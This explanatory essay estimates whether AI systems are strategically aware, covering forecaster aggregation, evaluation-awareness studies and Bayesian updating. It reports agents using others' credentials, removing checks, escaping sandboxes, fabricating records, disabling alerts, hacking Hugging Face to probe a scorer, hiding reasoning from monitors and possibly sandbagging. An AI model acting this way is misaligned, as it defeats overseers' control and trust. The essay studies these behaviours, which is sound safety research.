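Garfinkel's review gives a reason to think that many people's doubts were about the other properties. In summarising Carlsmith's argument, he says it might be quite hard to build an autonomous weapon that can predict the most relevant effects of its actions but can't predict that killing its overseer would stop the overseer from switching it off. Someone who finds this convincing will think an advanced planner is very likely to be strategically aware.

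Garfinkel also suggested merging advanced capabilities and strategic awareness into a single condition, which a system would meet if it could accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it very significant, long-lasting power over its users. Carlsmith replied that this would include systems that could work out such plans without using them to pursue any objective, and he wanted to exclude such systems. Garfinkel's definition would also make it even harder to extract a probability for awareness alone.

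Low answers to the second premise could again reflect doubts about planning alone. In his reply to Aschenbrenner, even Carlsmith said it was highly plausible, but not guaranteed, that planning and strategic awareness together give systems an advantage in work that brings power.

Neither premise says that anyone deploys an APS system. The fourth premise, about trillion-dollar damage, is the first that does, so the probability that the first four premises are all true is a lower bound on the probability that strategically aware systems are deployed by 2070. This bound is 14% for Carlsmith, 47% for Kokotajlo and about 0.005% for Thorstad. The bounds are low because they include only the cases in which deployed systems do enormous harm. Thorstad could be almost certain that strategically aware systems will be in use by 2070 and still give his estimates if he expects those systems to be harmless.

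The starting number of 70% is therefore consistent with every answer in the table, but this is weak support because 20% would be too. The 70% is for awareness in 2027, while the reviewers were mostly estimating something more demanding with a much later deadline.

### The median and the geometric mean of odds

To compare a credence with a group's, we have to combine the group's answers into one number. Good Judgment used the median, the middle answer when they are sorted. It isn't affected by how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. If the forecaster who put feasibility at 5% had put it at 0.001%, the median would still have been 67.5%.

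This is a weakness if the extreme answer comes from someone who knows something the others don't. An alternative is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 and 90% is odds of 9. To combine *n* people's answers, we multiply their odds and take the *n*th root. For 50% and 90%, this gives odds of √(1 × 9) = 3, which is a probability of 75%. The ordinary average is 70%.

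Another advantage of the geometric mean is that if everyone agrees a test result should triple the odds, the group gets the same answer whether people update before or after combining their estimates. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, the geometric mean was also slightly more accurate than the median, but giving recent forecasts more weight improved accuracy by more than switching from the median to the geometric mean did. By that standard, the choice between the September and May figures matters more than the choice of method.

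The table applies both methods to the eleven reviewers who answered both questions and to the superforecasters' first round. It counts the anonymous computer scientist's answer as 99%.

| Group | Premise | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Feasible | 65% | 66% |
| Reviewers | Incentives | 80% | 70% |
| Superforecasters, September 2022 | Feasible | 67.5% | 60% |
| Superforecasters, September 2022 | Incentives | 85% | 100% |

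The last figure is absurd because two superforecasters answered 100%. That corresponds to infinite odds, which makes the geometric mean of the odds infinite whatever the other nineteen answered. If we replace those two answers with 99%, the figure falls to 85%, and if we use 99.9%, it falls to 88%.

The reviewers' 66% also depends heavily on one unclear answer. Carlsmith wasn't sure whether the computer scientist had written "over 99%" or "over 0.99%". The second reading lowers the geometric mean for feasibility from 66% to 46% but leaves the median at 65%. The median is safer for data like these, because a single unclear answer or rash 100% can outweigh all the others in a geometric mean.

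It matters more whether we multiply the premises' probabilities before or after taking the median across people. The superforecasters' September medians for the first two premises multiply to 57%, but if we multiply each person's two answers and then take the median of the products, we get 42%. For the reviewers, the figures are 52% and 44%. Multiplying each person's answers first is better, because a reviewer's credence in the incentives premise is conditional on APS systems being feasible in the way that reviewer imagines.

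### How far to defer

Carlsmith updated only a little toward the superforecasters. He gave three main reasons:

- He had read their written arguments and they hadn't moved him much.
- He was unsure how far to defer to their raw numbers, especially on long-range questions, where their record is less proven.
- He already knew that many thoughtful people thought the risk lower than he did.

Carlsmith acknowledged a problem with the first reason. Skilled forecasters may do better mainly because they weigh familiar considerations correctly, and their writing might not show this. Someone could therefore find all their arguments unimpressive and still be wrong to ignore their estimates.

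The third reason justifies making only a small update, but it doesn't justify making none. Suppose Gita starts at 70% and thinks there is a 75% chance that a panel will give a lower number than hers. If the panel's number were higher, she would move up to 76%. For her credence today to equal the average of the credences she might hold later, she must move down to 68% if the panel's number is lower, because 25% × 76% + 75% × 68% = 70%. The downward move is small because she already expected a lower number.

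Some evidence supports the doubt about long-range questions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved. But the superforecasters were worse than the experts at predicting AI progress. Across three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, while the experts gave 24.6%. The superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI systems would reach gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025.

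This is a reason to suspect that the September 2022 median for feasibility was too low, since superforecasters gave both sets of forecasts at about the same time. But it doesn't justify trusting whoever is most worried about AI, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

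The experts' numbers also depend on who took part. Their median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already worry about AI may be more likely to become experts on its risks or to accept an invitation to forecast them. But some people go to these meetups because they have studied the arguments and found them convincing, so it would be a mistake simply to discount their views. The selection of superforecasters may not have been perfect either, since one participant said he had been counted as a superforecaster but "really" wasn't one.

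More discussion might not resolve these disagreements. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, people concerned about AI and people sceptical of the risk examined their disagreement together. Their estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 started about 20 percentage points apart, and neither side moved much toward the other. The researchers expected that learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions they found would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

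Most of this disagreement is about premises other than strategic awareness. Anyone who deferred to the May 2023 superforecasters on feasibility and incentives would move up from Carlsmith's figures. But there is no group estimate for awareness by 2027, so the starting number should stay at 70%. The superforecasters' later answers may also reflect what they had seen GPT-4 do, so anyone who moves toward them shouldn't then update fully on tests of GPT-4.

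### Estimates from language models

Language models can now give probabilities too, and some of them forecast well. The ForecastBench benchmark compares AI systems' forecasts with those of superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that 17 AI entries placed above the superforecasters on its preliminary ranking for one type of question. Good Judgment replied in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that nobody had yet tested people and AI systems on the same questions at the same time with the same information. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is reasonable.

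Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a newer panel whose forecasts are indirectly relevant to strategic awareness. The median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat the benchmark by 2028. Many added that AI does well on weather, sports and finance, where data is plentiful, but struggles with geopolitics. Geopolitics is much closer to what a system must understand to predict the effects of power, so beating the benchmark wouldn't show that a system is strategically aware.

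Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, a question taken from a survey of AI researchers. He asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question gave a median of 5%, and the middle 90% of them ranged from 0% to 70%.

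The models' agreement is weak evidence that their estimates are right. The models were trained on much of the same text, including published surveys on this question, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk concludes that their answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and probably reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by later training. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher figures. This might mean that more capable models estimate the risk more accurately, but Kauk warns that price is an imperfect measure of capability and that the link between price and the estimates is only a correlation.

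When models' errors are correlated, adding more models eventually does little to improve their average. If *n* equally good estimates have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, their average is only as reliable as that of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent estimates. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, the 241 models would be equivalent to about two independent estimates. Twenty-one models would be equivalent to 1.9, so the other 220 would add almost nothing.

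Kauk's question is also further from strategic awareness than Carlsmith's premises are, because it covers extinction through human misuse of AI, which could happen with systems that understand nothing about power. So we can't derive a lower bound for awareness from the models' 10% the way we could from the superforecasters' 80%.

The estimator could ask the same models directly about strategic awareness. They would have fewer published estimates to repeat, but their answers would still draw on mostly the same sources. Asking the models for reasons would be more useful, because a reason the estimator had missed can be checked without trusting the model's number.

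## Collecting evidence from current models

The starting estimate of 70% doesn't account for how existing models perform, so we can now use their performance as evidence. Researchers have learned a lot about whether models know what they are and notice when they are being tested, but much less about whether models use an understanding of power when they plan. Under Carlsmith's definition, that use of power in planning decides whether a system is strategically aware.

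A system is strategically aware if it makes plans, has a picture of the world that covers the effects of power fairly accurately, and uses that picture in its plans. The definition doesn't require situational awareness, but a system needs some of it to understand what being turned off would mean. If a system can recognise a test, its behavior in tests may be a poor guide to its behavior once deployed, which makes every other result harder to interpret.

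### What models know about themselves

Early results conflicted. According to Hadshar, Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that their models were unaware of some basic facts about themselves or their training. In 2023, Langosco and colleagues asked another model the same questions, and it got 85% right. Neither result is strong evidence about strategic awareness, because a model can memorise the correct answers without connecting them to itself.

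Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, tested the simpler ability to use a remembered fact that the question doesn't mention. They trained language models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots but showed them no example conversations. One of the chatbots, Pangolin, answers every question in German and is made by a fictional company called Latent AI. The researchers then asked the models, in English, how Latent AI's chatbot would answer a question about the weather. To succeed, a model had to remember that Latent AI makes Pangolin and that Pangolin speaks German, and then reply in German.

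The models failed when the training text repeated the same description of each chatbot. After the researchers reworded each description in 300 ways, GPT-3 and Meta's LLaMA-1 could do the task if the question named the chatbot, and had some success if it named only the company. Larger versions did better.

These models are very old by 2026 standards, and Berglund and colleagues thought GPT-3 had weak situational awareness at best. But the models' need to see facts worded in different ways is still informative, because the internet may contain only a few descriptions of a particular safety test, while it repeats the same facts about bosses, armies and bank accounts in many different words. If newer models learn similarly, they should apply general facts about power more easily than obscure facts about their own position.

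In 2024, Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which covers seven components of situational awareness. In one part, a model reads a short text and must say whether it comes from a test or from real use. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) reports some recent scores on the dataset. A model from the LFM family scored 42.4 on the tasks the researchers counted as valid, and between 39.4 and 41.5 after various kinds of further training. LFM models aren't among the leading ones, so these scores are weak evidence about the best systems on sale.

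Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a broader comparison with people in *AwarenessBench*. They gave 18 models 14,381 questions covering 15 abilities. Twelve high-school students, twelve PhD students and twelve engineers answered 153 of these questions. On those 153, the best model scored 66.8 out of 100 and the median model scored 57.9, while the engineers averaged 66.7, the PhD students 65.8 and the high-school students 62.7. The median model beat people at only one ability, judging whether a text comes from training, testing or real use.

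Most of the models were much worse than people at monitoring their own reasoning and knowing the limits of their knowledge. This is only a weak reason to doubt strategic awareness, partly because the models date from 2025 or earlier and partly because the overall score includes abilities that have little to do with power. For example, in the full set of questions, a model gets credit for naming the same favourite ice cream flavour every time.

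High scores are also ambiguous, because a model may have memorised the answers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) found that studies reporting situational awareness had not ruled this out.

### Telling a test from real use

The most common way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model the transcript of a conversation or task and ask whether it came from a test. A correct answer shows that the model can recognize a test when asked, but not that it thinks about whether it is being tested while doing a task.

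In 2025, Needham and colleagues tested how well nine leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. They measured this by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, which are systems that carry out tasks using tools.

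*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method with 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. The twelve models tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

They also found that such scores can mislead in two ways. A question that works well for one model can leave another doing little better than guessing, and using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. Models' ratings also depend on who wrote the transcript. Every model rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. So if most of the real transcripts came from Claude and most of the tests from GPT, a model could get a high score by recognising writing styles.

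Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice without a prompt. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

Open-weight models have done worse. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 37 of them, all fairly small, and 24 did better than guessing. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Training a model to follow instructions raised its score by 0.05 to 0.17, while making it ten times larger added only about 0.07.

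Much of this ability came from recognising the layout of an exam. The researchers also varied the layout and purpose of prompts separately, so that some tests looked like casual chats and some real requests looked like exam questions. On these prompts, the best score fell to 0.622. The score for one of Google's Gemma models fell from 0.676 to 0.508, almost the same as guessing.

Nayan and colleagues compared six possible measures of evaluation awareness, and only one of the 15 correlations between them was statistically significant. Models that were better at spotting tests were less influenced by how someone framed a harmful request, for example as a hypothetical. A high score on one measure is therefore very weak evidence of high scores on the others.

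*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found a consistent relationship between size and evaluation awareness in four families of models. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 37-model study's finding about size, which concerns the answers models give, because the 2025 paper measured whether a model's internal activity distinguishes tests from real use. Internal activity can distinguish the two even when a model's answers are often wrong. When Nayan and colleagues reworded some questions, one model's accuracy fell from 58% to 34%, but a simple classifier reading models' internal activity could still separate tests from real use almost perfectly. Bigger models may also use better clues, as the title of *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) states.

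*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar gap between what models represent and what they write. Internal activity distinguished tests from real use in all six models, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions gave no sign that it suspected a test. The internal signal was also almost useless for predicting which answers would mention a test.

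In the two models that the researchers followed through training, the distinction was already present after pretraining. This is limited support for the argument that awareness can be a by-product of predicting text, because a model that has learned that maths problems differ from chats hasn't necessarily learned that someone is testing it.

### Suspicion in written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can count how often the models mention being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

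The system cards of 2026, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model, suggest that the trend continued:

- Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models did.
- For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness".
- For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called the rates of evaluation awareness significant and noted that the model didn't always put it into words.
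- OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).
- Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), concluded from Google's safety report that evaluation awareness was much higher in Argon, but that its effect on the results was unclear.

The developers use different tests, so nobody can rank their models from these statements. The counts may also be too low. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post, argues that Anthropic underestimated evaluation awareness in that model, and that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model doesn't write down. Heidari and colleagues write that an outside evaluator has already declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often that the results would have been unreliable.

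Counting how often a model mentions being tested, using tests alone, can't show whether it recognizes tests or is suspicious all the time. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes how OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen addressed this in November 2026. They compared six models' behavior in a safety test about respecting warnings with their behavior in roughly similar situations from real work in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

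Models suspect a test more often when they are being tested, but many of their suspicions are false. Suppose a model suspects a test in 70% of tests and 10% of real tasks. If only one task in a hundred is a test, its suspicions will be right about 7% of the time, even though it can tell tests from real tasks fairly well.

All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. People usually worry about the opposite, that models will behave well only while someone is checking. Hsu and Arnesen suggest that the results depended on what a model thought the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they correctly identified its purpose, but in only 22.8% of those in which they assumed it was about resisting malicious instructions and presumably treated genuine warnings as tricks.

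This is relevant to strategic awareness because developers have power over a model. The models were reasoning about what the people in charge wanted, which takes some understanding of the models' own position, but they often got it wrong. The researchers caution that the test cases only approximately matched real ones and that six models is a small sample.

### Understanding of power and its effects

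A direct test of this condition would be to ask a model Carlsmith's two questions, about computing power and being turned off. AwarenessBench doesn't list this ability among its 15, but some of its questions test skills a model would need to answer Carlsmith's questions well. For one, the model must work out where Sophia thinks Benjamin thinks William thinks the turnip is. Predicting how a company's board will respond to a takeover bid requires the same kind of reasoning about what people believe about one another. For another, the model must choose which is the more viable way for it to persuade someone, writing thoughtful replies or relying on its charm, wit and beauty. This is close to a question about power because it concerns the model's means of influence.

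On average, the models scored 161% above chance on questions about other people's beliefs, and 62% above chance on questions about what is possible for the model itself. Most of this difference may come from how many answers each question offers. On a question with two options, chance is 50%, so a perfect score is 100% above chance. If all the questions about the model itself had two options, 62% above chance would mean the models got 81% of them right.

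Some tests that mention power measure the desires a model expresses rather than its strategic awareness. Hadshar reports that in experiments by Perez and colleagues, language models that were larger or had more training on human feedback were more likely to express a desire to gain power and avoid shutdown. A model can express this desire because characters in science fiction do, even if it can't predict what would happen if it acted on it.

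Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a more relevant test, which measures how effectively a model can plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1. Influence over people is a form of power, and a campaign can hardly succeed without some idea of how people will respond. But the test only compares models with each other, so we can't tell from it whether any of them understands influence as well as a person does. A plan that real people would see through may also succeed in a simulation.

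Anthropic's study of Mythos 5 is weak evidence about a different kind of power. The model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and Anthropic concluded from its internal activity that it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If this is right, the model represents the limits of what people permit. But it could do so without being able to predict what people will do when someone crosses those limits, just as a new employee can know a rule exists without knowing whether anyone enforces it.

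Predictions about real events would be better evidence than any of this, because a model can't have memorised the answers. Researchers could ask a model what a strike, a court order or a new set of sanctions will lead to, wait six months, and compare its accuracy with that of working managers who answered at the same time. The superforecasters' comment that AI systems struggle with geopolitics suggests that models might do worse on such questions than we would expect from their overall forecasting scores.

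### Using that understanding in plans

Leading products clearly make plans, or do something close enough for Carlsmith's purposes. Companies give them programming and research work that takes many steps. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that AI was making research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times faster. This doesn't mean that the systems plan as well as researchers do, and Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5 to be far from able to substitute for its scientists and engineers. Success at this work supports only the first condition, because someone can plan a large piece of software without thinking about who has power over whom.

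The evidence about power comes mostly from agents that broke rules. Infobae lists several things that OpenAI's audits found models doing:

- using other people's credentials to complete tasks
- removing checks that blocked their progress
- trying to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data
- fabricating records without telling the user

In the first three cases, the model gained access or removed a restriction because this would help it finish its work. We'd expect such behavior from a planner that understands why access is useful.

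Habit could also explain it, as it probably explains why the hide-and-seek agents locked away the ramp. A programming agent that has practised on thousands of tasks could have learned to try any password it finds. Habit best explains actions that are rewarded quickly and come up often in training, and is a weaker explanation when an agent has to combine several unfamiliar steps, none of which is useful alone.

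OpenAI also described an agent inside the company that turned off security alerts. A user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent took this to include the alerts. If this explanation is right, the case is evidence that the agent did not accurately understand power, because an agent that knew what the alerts were for would probably have asked before disabling them. Someone reading only the log, however, might think the agent was trying to escape oversight.

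The largest incident of 2026 is harder to explain as a habit or a misunderstanding. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In August, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

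If METR is right, the agents saw access to another company's systems as a way to learn what would earn a good score. If so, they recognised that something they didn't control would decide whether they succeeded, and acted to find out more about it. This is probably the best evidence that current systems use an understanding of power in their plans. The agents provide less evidence than the same number of independent agents would, because they were in contact with each other and may have run on the same model.

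It is less clear how accurate their understanding was. Breaking into a well-known company is likely to attract attention. The agents may have failed to foresee how people would react, which would count against strategic awareness, or they may have foreseen the reaction and cared only about the score, which would not count against it. METR's conclusion about the agents' goals is consistent with either explanation.

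In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It said that disclosures about models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. An estimator shouldn't count this change as further evidence of strategic awareness, because it is a reaction to the disclosed incidents, which the estimator can count directly.

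A model's written reasoning sometimes shows expected consequences affecting its choice. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which Gemini 4 Argon considered tampering with a compiler, the program that turns code into a form a computer can run. It reasoned that this would make it a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper, and told itself not to do it. Claude 3.7's reasoning about its biology score was similar. In both cases, the model predicted how people with power over it would respond and chose an action accordingly. But we can't tell from two passages how often this happens, because people are much more likely to quote striking passages than routine ones.

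Some models can also hide their reasoning from a monitor, a second system that reads it and looks for signs of trouble. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. He also reports that Argon can often evade monitoring when it has a reason to, although it then does worse on hard tasks. A model needs some idea of what the monitor can see to hide a plan deliberately, but it doesn't need to know what would happen if the plan worked, so this evidence supports only a small part of the third condition.

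Models can also fail to use what they know when they plan. In an exercise with expert teams that Mowshowitz describes, Claude Mythos 5.2 was highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it cited work with only a shallow connection to the problem and overestimated the novelty of its minor variations on existing work. The exercise was about science, so it is weak evidence about how models reason about power. Still, a model with the same fault could, when planning for a business, choose a supplier that sanctions forbid the user to pay.

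### Which conditions current systems meet

The leading products of late 2026 combine broad knowledge with planning, so Carlsmith's 2021 view that existing systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both no longer fits them well. The table gives a verdict on each condition, followed by two aspects of situational awareness that affect how to read the evidence.

| Condition | Verdict for leading systems in late 2026 | What remains disputed or unmeasured |
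|---|---|---|
| Makes and carries out plans | Met | How well the plans hold up in long, unfamiliar work |
| Understands the effects of power about as well as people do | Probably met for many forms of power | The benchmarks above test only parts of this understanding, and none compares models with people on power as a whole |
| Uses that understanding in plans | Probably met in some cases | Whether habit explains some of the cases, how accurate the understanding is, and how often systems use it in ordinary work |
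| Knows that it is an AI that people can turn off | Probably met | How much of this is memorised |
| Can tell a test from real use (not required by the definition) | Partly met | How often models notice without a prompt, and how often they keep it to themselves |

The verdict on understanding relies partly on the agents' behavior, since an agent can't use an understanding it doesn't have, so the second and third rows aren't independent. If habit explains the break-in at Hugging Face and the borrowed credentials, both verdicts are weaker.

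The conclusion about whether AI systems use their strategic understanding is also less certain for publicly sold products than for AI systems in general, because the Hugging Face agents were in a test and the agent that turned off the alerts was working inside OpenAI. Developers may sell the same models with tighter restrictions. These don't remove a system's understanding, but they can reduce how often it faces tasks that would reveal it.

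Developers could settle much of the dispute about habit with records they already have. Suppose an agent used an administrator's password because its own account couldn't open a file. The developer could repeat the task many times in a sealed copy of the environment, changing one fact each time. In one version, the agent's own account can open the file. In another, the password belongs to someone with no more access than the agent has. In a third, the agent can ask a colleague who is able to grant permission. An agent that tries the password in every version is probably following a habit. If it tries the password only when the password would give it access that it needs and can't get another way, it is using its understanding of who can do what.

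## Updating the number on test results

If a developer ran that experiment and the agent tried the password only when it needed the access, the estimator's credence in strategic awareness should rise. Bayes' rule determines how far. Anna used it earlier to work out whether the shop was open, but it is quicker to apply with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

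The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Anna's lights were on 95% of the time when the shop was open and 20% of the time when it was closed, so the ratio was 4.75. Her 40% corresponds to odds of 40/60, and multiplying these by the ratio gives new odds of about 3.17. To turn odds back into a probability, we divide them by one plus the odds. This gives 3.17/4.17, or 76%, the same answer as before.

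Suppose an estimator is 50% confident that a system is strategically aware, which is odds of 1 to 1. A test comes out positive for 80% of aware systems and 20% of unaware ones. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 80/20 = 4, so the odds rise to 4 to 1 and the estimator's confidence rises to 80%. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 20/80 = 1/4, so the odds fall to 1 to 4 and the estimator's confidence falls to 20%.

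Someone who started at 20% would reach only 50% after the positive result, and someone who started at 90% would reach 97%. Both would multiply their odds by four, so people can agree on how strong the evidence from a test is without agreeing on a prior.

A test is useful only if aware and unaware systems pass it at different rates. If 95% of aware systems and 95% of unaware ones can name the company that made them, a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the probability estimate unchanged.

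### Systems that hide what they understand

An aware system might fail the test on purpose. If half of the aware systems that the test would have detected do this, the detection rate falls from 80% to 40%, and the share of aware systems with a negative result rises from 20% to 60%. The likelihood ratio of a negative result is then 60/80 = 3/4, so a negative result lowers the credence only from 50% to 43%.

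| Share of detectable systems that hide | Detection rate | Credence after a positive | Credence after a negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Half | 40% | 67% | 43% |
| Three quarters | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| All | 0% | 0% | 56% |

If half of the aware systems hide their understanding, a positive result still doubles the odds that a system is aware, but a negative result reduces them by only a quarter. This is because hiding adds aware systems to the negative results, while unaware systems can't deliberately fake a positive result.

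A positive result also becomes weaker evidence, because false alarms make up more of the remaining positives. The difference is much clearer with fewer false alarms. If only 2% of unaware systems set off the test, then when half of the detectable systems hide, the credence after a positive result falls from 98% to 95%, but the credence after a negative result rises from 17% to 38%.

In the table's third row, aware and unaware systems test positive equally often, so the result should not change the estimate. If concealment is more common than that, a negative result is slight evidence of awareness. Few estimators will believe concealment is so common, since to conceal its awareness a system must recognise the test, have a reason to fail it and fail convincingly. But the systems that best understand their position are also the best at concealment, so a negative result should count for less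 as systems become more capable.

### Google DeepMind's eleven tasks

Google DeepMind has relied heavily on negative results. In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues there published eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth, the ability to get around oversight unnoticed. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one of the eleven, called "Max Tokens". An agent is given a task that requires a long answer, but a settings file severely limits how much the agent can write at a time. To succeed, it has to notice the limit and edit the file.

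In a stealth test called "Strategic Rule Breaking", the agent answers customer support requests. It can work faster by ignoring the rules, but a separate system occasionally checks its work and penalises violations. The agent gets the best score if it works out how the checks operate and breaks the rules when it is unlikely to get caught.

"Max Tokens" tests a small part of strategic awareness. An agent solves it by using the fact that changing a setting would let it do more. Carlsmith's question about what a system could do with more computing power is similar. But the agent doesn't need to know anything about money, law or how people respond to a loss of control.

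Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, solved three of eleven situational awareness tasks and one of four stealth tasks. It had 50 attempts at each, with software that prompted it to reason and reflect on its plans. It did notably better than the Gemini 2.5 models on two situational awareness tasks, one of which involved reading logs, and much worse on one stealth task. Its other results were broadly similar to theirs. Google DeepMind concluded that the model lacked the abilities it would need to seriously undermine human control.

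### The safety case and its review

Phuong and colleagues had already used the tests in a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs had two steps:

1. A model with goals its developer didn't intend can cause severe harm only if it has both basic situational awareness and stealth as good as that of the most skilled humans.
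2. The test results show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both steps are right, the model cannot do severe harm by scheming, and nobody has to find out what its goals are.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) challenged both steps. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, with little involvement from Google DeepMind. They disputed the claim that severe harm requires stealth by citing the faulty CrowdStrike software update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. A single bad change had got past ordinary checks without anyone hiding it.

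Their discussion of the test results matters more for estimating awareness. For each claim, they asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, which is the comparison a likelihood ratio quantifies. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that current models don't reliably show the behaviors the situational awareness tasks measure, but only weak support for the claim that the models lack the basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment.

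A model's failure on the tasks only partly supports the claim that it will lack strategic awareness when deployed. It might fail because it gives up too early or is bad at using tools. It might also have little awareness in a short test but gain more in real use from its instructions, retrieved documents and memory of earlier sessions. Most of the tasks take place in a single session, so they would miss this gain.

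Barrett and colleagues published no likelihood ratios because they considered the inputs too subjective and the tests too similar to each other, and thought the real dispute was about what the tests measure. The exercise helped them examine the evidence from different angles, but they didn't find its outputs useful. Someone who needs a probability still has to choose ratios. If "moderate" means a ratio of 1/4 and "weak" means 4/5, a person who started at 50% on both questions would drop to 20% that models reliably show the measured behaviors, but only to 44% that they have the awareness that matters in deployment.

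The reviewers set out to show that the system wasn't safe, and they applied standards from industries such as aviation. They also couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or meant it only as research. These things may make their overall verdict harsh, but they don't affect the reviewers' point about the evidence. A model that is bad at editing files will fail most of these tasks whether or not it understands its situation.

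Barrett and colleagues also objected that nobody had ruled out sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. They argued that even a little strategic awareness would let a model deliberately fail tests of that awareness, and would give it an incentive to do so. The incentive is debatable, because a model that understands tests may have no goal that failing them would serve. But a model can clearly recognize a test, since in an easier version of "Max Tokens", Gemini 3 Pro wrote that the task was probably a test of its ability to modify its own constraints.

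For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind did look for sandbagging, using automated checks and people who read the transcripts. They found several signs that the model knew it was in an artificial environment, but no sandbagging. Such checks restore some of the value of a negative result, although readers can expose a hiding system only if it writes something revealing. In the earlier example with half of the detectable systems hiding, 60 of every 100 aware systems test negative, and 40 of those 60 are hiding. If readers expose 32 of the 40 and never wrongly flag an unaware system, 28 aware systems remain among the unexplained negatives, alongside 80 unaware ones. The credence after an unexplained negative is then 28/108, or 26%, instead of 43%.

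### Ten similar tests

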